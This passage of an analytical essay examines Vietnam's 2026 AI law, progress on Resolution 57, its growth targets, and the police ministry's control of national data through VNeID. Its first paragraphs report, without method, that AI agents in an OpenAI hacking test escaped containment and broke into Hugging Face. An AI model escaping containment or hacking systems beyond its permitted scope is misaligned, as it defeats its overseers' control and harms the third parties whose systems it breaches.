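The science ministry has addressed the question of control more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a controlled test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly to allow time to make them safe. Four days later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed international cooperation on testing and early warning.

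*Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (Việt Nam News, 2026) reports a 30 September reply to the newspaper from the Ministry of Science and Technology's research institute for digital technology. The institute accepted that advanced AI brings significant new risks, but said that a specific incident did not prove that AI in general had "spiraled out of human control". It said Vietnam would continue to use the technology while improving its governance in proportion to the risks, which it considered similar to the European Commission's approach.

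As evidence, it cited the Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect in March 2026 together with a national ethics framework. The law treats AI as a key driver of growth and encourages controlled testing. It states that AI does not replace human authority or responsibility, and that people must keep the power to oversee AI systems and intervene. Tô Lâm's remark in June therefore restated a principle that was already law. The institute said that legal liability stays with a system's developers, providers, deployers and users, however autonomous the system becomes.

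Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it applies only after harm occurs, and Vietnamese courts would struggle to enforce it against a developer abroad. Amodei's concern was whether developers can make their systems safe at all. The legal duty to keep the power to intervene is more relevant to that concern, but a law can require control that no one knows how to guarantee. OpenAI's agents had escaped an environment designed to contain them.

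### Results after eighteen months

On 1 July 2026 the Politburo held a conference to review the first eighteen months of Resolution 57. More than 568,000 people took part, in Hanoi and at 3,662 connected sites. According to official figures in VNA's *Politburo sets six priorities for implementing Resolution No. 57* (2026), agencies had completed 1,245 of the 1,469 tasks with deadlines, or 84.8 per cent, and the state had issued more than 400 legal documents, including 30 laws. 5G mobile networks covered 91.9 per cent of the population, and local authorities processed more than 93 per cent of their files online.

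Tô Lâm was less impressed and said implementation was the biggest bottleneck, according to VGP's *Top leader calls for stronger breakthroughs in implementation of Resolution 57* (2026). He set out a rule that a task is complete only when it has produced a working product, verifiable data, actual users and a measurable gain. The 84.8 per cent figure means little by that standard, since the report to the conference acknowledged that agencies had finished many tasks administratively without a working product or a measurable effect. Vietnam had mastered few technologies and brought few products to market, and many projects were still plans or pilots.

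Spending was also slow. At the meeting on 25 June, Tô Lâm said agencies had paid out only 12.2 per cent of the money for digital transformation, compared with 23.35 per cent for public investment as a whole. He concluded that the main obstacle was now the ability of agencies to carry out their plans, rather than policy or funding. That is a fair reading where money is unspent, but it is less convincing for research, which a VietNamNet article on the resolution's goals described as fragmented and underfunded.

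He deserves credit for candour, since he could have declared success on the task count alone. But he blames the officials below him, and the method he chose may be part of the problem. The centre had handed out 1,937 tasks and threatened to punish delay, which gives officials a strong reason to finish the paperwork first. His remedies, which include a 100-day plan to clear the bottlenecks, quarterly evaluations and the prompt replacement of officials who fall short, add more of the same pressure. The rule about products and users could make paper results less rewarding if inspectors apply it honestly to their own superiors' projects.

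The Politburo has also decided to raise the share of party committee members with scientific or technical qualifications from 5 per cent to between 10 and 15 per cent. This may help more than further inspections, because committees need members who can tell a working product from a demonstration.

### What the growth figures can show

The economy grew by about 7 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. In July 2026 the Central Committee set a goal of at least 10 per cent for that year. If growth stayed at 8 per cent in 2026, the economy would have to grow by about 10.5 per cent a year over the next four years to meet the target for the second half of the decade.

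An article published by Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes such a pace as unprecedented but "entirely feasible" if the country mobilises all its resources. Independent analysts are more doubtful. Le Hong Hiep, the ISEAS researcher, told the Associated Press that the target would be "tremendously challenging", because Vietnam has few new sources of growth and still depends on exports, foreign investment and infrastructure spending in an unfavourable world economy. He warned that the country could face significant economic problems within a few years if it is not careful. Vietnam also missed its more modest goal of 6.5 to 7 per cent for 2021–2025, partly because of the pandemic.

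The rise in growth from 7 to 8 per cent does not show that Resolution 57 is working. Tô Lâm signed it ten days before 2025 began, and much of the legislation came later. Research usually takes years to affect production. Meanwhile, the authorities were restarting delayed property and infrastructure projects, which add to GDP as soon as construction begins. Exports and foreign investment can also raise growth without any new Vietnamese technology. Likewise, a bad year would not prove that the resolution had failed, since a fall in foreign demand could hide an improvement in productivity.

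A better test is where the growth comes from. Resolution 57 includes one such measure, a target for total factor productivity, but economists can only estimate that figure, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from total growth. The remainder also rises when factories run closer to full capacity, so it takes several years of data to separate a lasting gain from a good year. Sales of technology developed by Vietnamese companies would be more direct evidence, as would faster productivity growth in industries that adopted the new tools than in similar industries that did not.

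In his speech closing the Central Committee meeting on 24 July 2026, Tô Lâm said that productivity and domestic strengths were not yet driving growth, according to Van Nguyen's *The third plenum of the Party Central Committee closed* (2026).

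## The dispute over police control of national data

Tô Lâm's growth programme depends on data, and the police ministry runs the country's main data store. The ministry keeps the national population database, operates the electronic identity app VNeID and the National Data Centre, and enforces the law on personal data. The government presents this arrangement as the quickest way to build modern public services. Critics object that the agency responsible for investigating dissent is acquiring a file on every citizen.

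### How the ministry came to run the system

Project 06 is named after Decision 06, which the prime minister issued in 2022, when Tô Lâm was Minister of Public Security. The project aimed to build services on the population database and electronic identity. VNeID followed nationwide in 2023, according to Nationality For All (2025), a group that works on statelessness. Tô Lâm's ministry carried out the project, but it is unclear how much of the design was his own.

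The ministry also became the supervisor of personal data while he was minister. A government decree of April 2023 gave the task mainly to its cybersecurity department. *Everyone is safe now* (2025), an article in the Asian Journal of Law and Society, describes this arrangement as centralised and not independent. Work on a full data protection law began in February 2024, three months before he left the ministry, according to *Making Sense of Vietnam’s Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025).

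The ministry's role grew further after he became General Secretary. In November 2024 the National Assembly passed the Data Law, which took effect on 1 July 2025. It covers all digital data, personal or not, and provides for the National Data Centre and a comprehensive national database. The ministry launched the centre as a unit in February 2025 and opened its first facility, National Data Centre No. 1, in Hanoi on 18 August. The prime minister said several more would follow, the police newspaper Công an Nhân dân reported in *PM attends inauguration of National Data Center No. 1* (2025).

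Also in February 2025, the ministry took control of MobiFone, the third-largest mobile operator, according to Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom. The Vietnamese Magazine's *The Quiet Passing of Việt Nam’s 2025 Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports that the ministry also took over duties from the science ministry.

### One citizen's record

Suppose a nurse in Đà Nẵng opens VNeID. Her identity record comes from the population database. Other parts of her life have joined it in stages, according to the rules listed in The Vietnamese Magazine's *Việt Nam's Push for Information Control*, an article of autumn 2025:

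| Part of her life | What goes through the system | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Exam registration and enrolment, with diplomas to follow | March 2025 |
| Tax | Her personal identification number, which replaces her tax number | July 2025 |
| Travel | Check-in for domestic flights | December 2025 |
| Work and health | An electronic social insurance book, with employment and treatment records | January 2026 |

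Her bank and phone company have probably contributed data too. The ministry says banks, phone companies and others have transferred about 268.7 million banking records and nearly 149 million mobile subscriber records to the population database (*VNeID offers 77 features, supports multiple groups of online public services*, Việt Nam News, 2026).

It is less clear who holds each record. By December 2025, the National Data Centre had copied 157 million records from 16 databases into its own store. In other cases, the VNeID app may only display a record that another agency keeps. The Vietnamese Magazine assumes that the police can see whatever passes through the app, which may overstate their access to some records.

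Decree 320, in force since 28 September 2026, sets out who may read people's information. People can see their own, and a private person or company needs their consent. State agencies and political organisations may obtain any information relevant to their functions, according to Việt Nam News' *New decree expands e-ID app, cuts paperwork and public service fees* (2026). That limit restricts a school board much more than it restricts the police ministry, whose functions are broad.

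In December 2025 VNeID had 67 million accounts and 50 functions. By October 2026 the ministry had issued 86.4 million accounts to citizens, and the app had more than 77 functions. Three to six million people use it each day, or 3 to 7 per cent of account holders, so most seem to open it only when they need something. The ministry also says that 49.7 per cent of applications for public services are now made online, about five times the earlier share. The much higher July figure for local authorities probably counts something else, such as files that officials process on a computer.

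### The government's case

A single trusted identity saves people from proving the same facts to each office. Under Decree 320, agencies may not demand a document that is already in the app and must look it up instead. The app can now hold 66 types of personal document, from passports to residence confirmations, and people can receive pensions and benefits through an account linked to it. Officials estimate that 11.5 million online applications in 2025 saved society more than 4 trillion đồng (about $150 million, or $13 per application), according to Nhan Dan's *National databases developed to drive digital transformation*.

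The system should also reduce petty corruption. Officials who cannot demand another document lose a common pretext for a bribe, and those who never meet applicants have fewer chances to ask for one. However, the ministry's figures cover only accounts, applications and savings, so they do not measure the effect on bribery.

The main argument for involving the police is that it would help fight fraud. More than 14.5 million Vietnamese accounts were compromised in 2024 (VietNamNet, *Vietnam imposes steep fines on illegal trade of personal data*). In October 2026, the police minister, Lương Tam Quang, told the National Assembly that stronger electronic identification would help eliminate anonymous SIM cards and fake accounts and counter AI impersonation (Việt Nam News, *Public security ministry proposes new law to tackle online fraud*, 2026).

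Tô Lâm has made the broader economic case himself. Visiting National Data Centre No. 1 on 29 December 2025, he called data "a strategic resource, a new form of wealth", according to VietNamNet. He said collecting it was only the first step, because its value came from turning it into knowledge, better decisions and useful services. He admitted that so far "we have essentially built the shell of the station". He called the work a national mission rather than the task of any single agency, but the police ministry remained responsible for governing data and helping the government run the centre.

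On 31 March 2026, Tô Lâm told the police ministry's party committee, of which he is still a standing member, that the police should help lay the foundation for double-digit growth. He also told them to protect the party and the political system, and to propose changes to the laws that define their own functions, according to the Ministry of Public Security's *General Secretary To Lam* (2026). In August he asked the police technology academy to direct its research toward strategic technologies, digital transformation and a larger "security industry", according to the ministry's *General Secretary and State President To Lam visits Security Technology and Engineering* (2026). His critics object to his treating growth and security as a single job for the police.

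### The critics' case

If the police can search tax, hospital, airline and university records together, an officer with a suspect's name would no longer need to ask each institution for its files. The police could also find a critic's employer, clinic and next flight in one place. The Vietnamese Magazine argues that no independent body prevents such overreach.

The ministry's record gives grounds for this concern. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Vietnam* (2026) describes the ministry as active in the "harsh repression of dissidents" and says the 2025 restructuring further increased its power. In its 2025 internet report, Freedom House gave Vietnam one out of six on state surveillance and zero out of six on companies' monitoring and collection of user data. Before the MobiFone takeover, the human rights group Project88 (2025) warned that the ministry might gain access to the personal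 data of 30 per cent of mobile subscribers.

In *Việt Nam’s Digital State*, Lê (2026) objects to Tô Lâm's description of data as a resource. Lê argues that if the state treats personal data as something to manage and not as a fundamental right, it may gain efficiency now but lose public trust later. The police ministry has also drafted a scheme that would give people points in VNeID for completing their profiles, updating their data and using online services. Critics compare it to China's social credit system, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam’s digital scoring proposal for VNeID raises doubts and anxiety*. The draft is much milder than this suggests, since it rewards use of the app and would start with a pilot, but it would give the ministry a running score of how far each citizen cooperates with its system.

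The newest dispute is over anonymity. In November 2026 the National Assembly passed a law on electronic identification, with 473 of the 478 participating deputies voting in favour (Hà Giang, 2026, *Quốc hội thông qua Luật Định danh và xác thực điện tử*). It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Social media, bank and other accounts will have to be tied to the national electronic identity, on a timetable set by the government (Dân trí, 2026, *Quốc hội luật hóa yêu cầu xác thực danh tính tài khoản*). The ministry's draft had extended electronic identification to "events, transactions and acts", and Hoàng Nam (2026) warned in *Việt Nam’s Draft Electronic ID Law Could Track Every Facebook ‘Like’* of how far that could reach.

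Quang replied on 4 November that the draft had several layers of protection. The system would collect only the minimum data, with consent, and would not copy the content of transactions, according to Việt Nam News' *Electronic identification must go hand in hand with privacy protection*. If the ministry keeps to this, it will not compile a list of everyone's likes, but it could still identify a critic, because the post is already public and the ministry can get the name behind the account under the law. Vietnamese courts have imprisoned people for posts, so the loss of anonymity matters even with these protections.

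The critics base their argument mostly on what the system makes possible. Neither Human Rights Watch's report nor The Vietnamese Magazine's article describes a case in which police used VNeID records against a dissident. The lack of an example weakens their argument, but such misuse would be hard to discover because the police supervise their own use of data and independent journalists risk prison.

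### Does the data protection law restrain the state?

The National Assembly's *Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to state agencies as well as companies. It requires that data be collected for a specific purpose, gives people the right to see and correct their records, and lets them complain, sue and claim compensation. Anyone who sells personal data can be fined ten times the illicit gain.

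The exceptions for the state are broad, however:

- Party and state agencies may combine personal data from different sources to serve "leadership, direction, state management" and development (Article 11).
- No agency needs consent for work that serves state management under specialised laws, or for preventing crime and responding to threats to national security (Article 19).
- People cannot withdraw consent or have their data deleted in those cases (Articles 10 and 14).
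- State agencies do not have to assess the impact of their data processing, as most larger companies must (Article 21).

Defenders of the law can point out that Article 19 also requires agencies that process data without consent to set up procedures, assess risks, inspect their own compliance and handle feedback. European law also lets authorities process data without consent in the public interest, and tax offices could not work if taxpayers had to agree first.

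The important difference from the European Union is in enforcement. Each EU member state has a data protection authority that is independent of the government, while Vietnam's main enforcer is the police ministry's cybersecurity department, A05, according to *Data Protection & Privacy 2027* (2026) by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. Another department of the same ministry, C06, runs VNeID. If the nurse suspects that C06 has misused her record, her complaint goes to A05, which answers to the same minister. Shivhare and colleagues, who are sympathetic to much of the law, write that this arrangement ties data protection closely to national security and public order.

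The law can restrain companies and probably careless local offices, but it does little to restrain the police. In April 2026 the ministry proposed fines of 50 to 70 million đồng (about $2,100 to $2,900) for people who fail to protect their own data, according to Đan Thanh (2026) in *Only in Việt Nam*.

### Do the services need police custody?

There are practical reasons for relying on the ministry. It already had the population database, and it opened the data centre three months ahead of schedule. Other agencies have been slower. Major General Nguyễn Ngọc Cường, the centre's director, told Nhan Dan that eight of the country's twelve key databases either lacked a shared platform or were far from complete. Handing identity records to a new agency now would cause delays and might create new weaknesses.

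But these are reasons for the police to run the identity service, not to hold or read the rest of the data. A hospital can confirm a nurse's identity through the population database without sending it her medical history. The database had already confirmed identities in response to 2.1 billion requests by December 2025. Quang's promise not to copy the content of transactions relies on the same separation between identity checks and other data.

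The analysis across agencies that Tô Lâm wants requires data from many sources, but the police need not control it, and planners studying hospital demand rarely need patients' names. The arrangement also gives the centre influence over its own rules. Thanh Luan (2025) reports in *National Data Center rolls out work plan for 2026* that the centre advised the ministry's leaders in 2025 on Resolution 57 and on preparations for the Data Law. Police custody of so much data is a political choice, and the government could change it while keeping electronic identities and online forms.

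### Are the systems reliable?

In the summer of 2025, as Vietnam merged its provinces, VNeID became so overloaded that users could not log in, and it displayed some people's details incorrectly. It failed repeatedly before National Day that September, when people tried to link their bank accounts to receive a government gift of 100,000 đồng, about $4. Hackers broke into the national credit database the same month, The Vietnamese Magazine reported.

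The VNeID outages happened when the government had given millions of people a reason to use the app at once. A ministry can fix this with more capacity, and the app has since added almost 20 million accounts. The hacked database, by contrast, belonged to the National Credit Information Centre, which dates from 1995, so the breach does not show that National Data Centre No. 1 is insecure. Supporters of centralisation could even cite the breach as a reason to move data to a better guarded site. The new centre has ten layers of physical security and round-the-clock monitoring, and Tô Lâm said in December 2025 that Vietnam must not trade security for convenience or speed.

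Yet a central store makes any failure more damaging. Anyone who breaks into it, or bribes someone inside, can reach far more than credit records, and guards offer little protection against an insider. Errors also spread further, because agencies that must take their information from the app will repeat its mistakes. Tô Lâm himself named poor data quality as a major obstacle. The population database held 107 million citizen records in December 2025, for a country of about 101 million people. Citizens living abroad may explain some of the difference.

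The Vietnamese Magazine finds the malfunctions somewhat reassuring, since a state that struggles to keep its app running will also struggle to use it to watch everyone. Tô Lâm is trying to fix these problems, but the clean, connected data needed to improve the services would also make surveillance easier.
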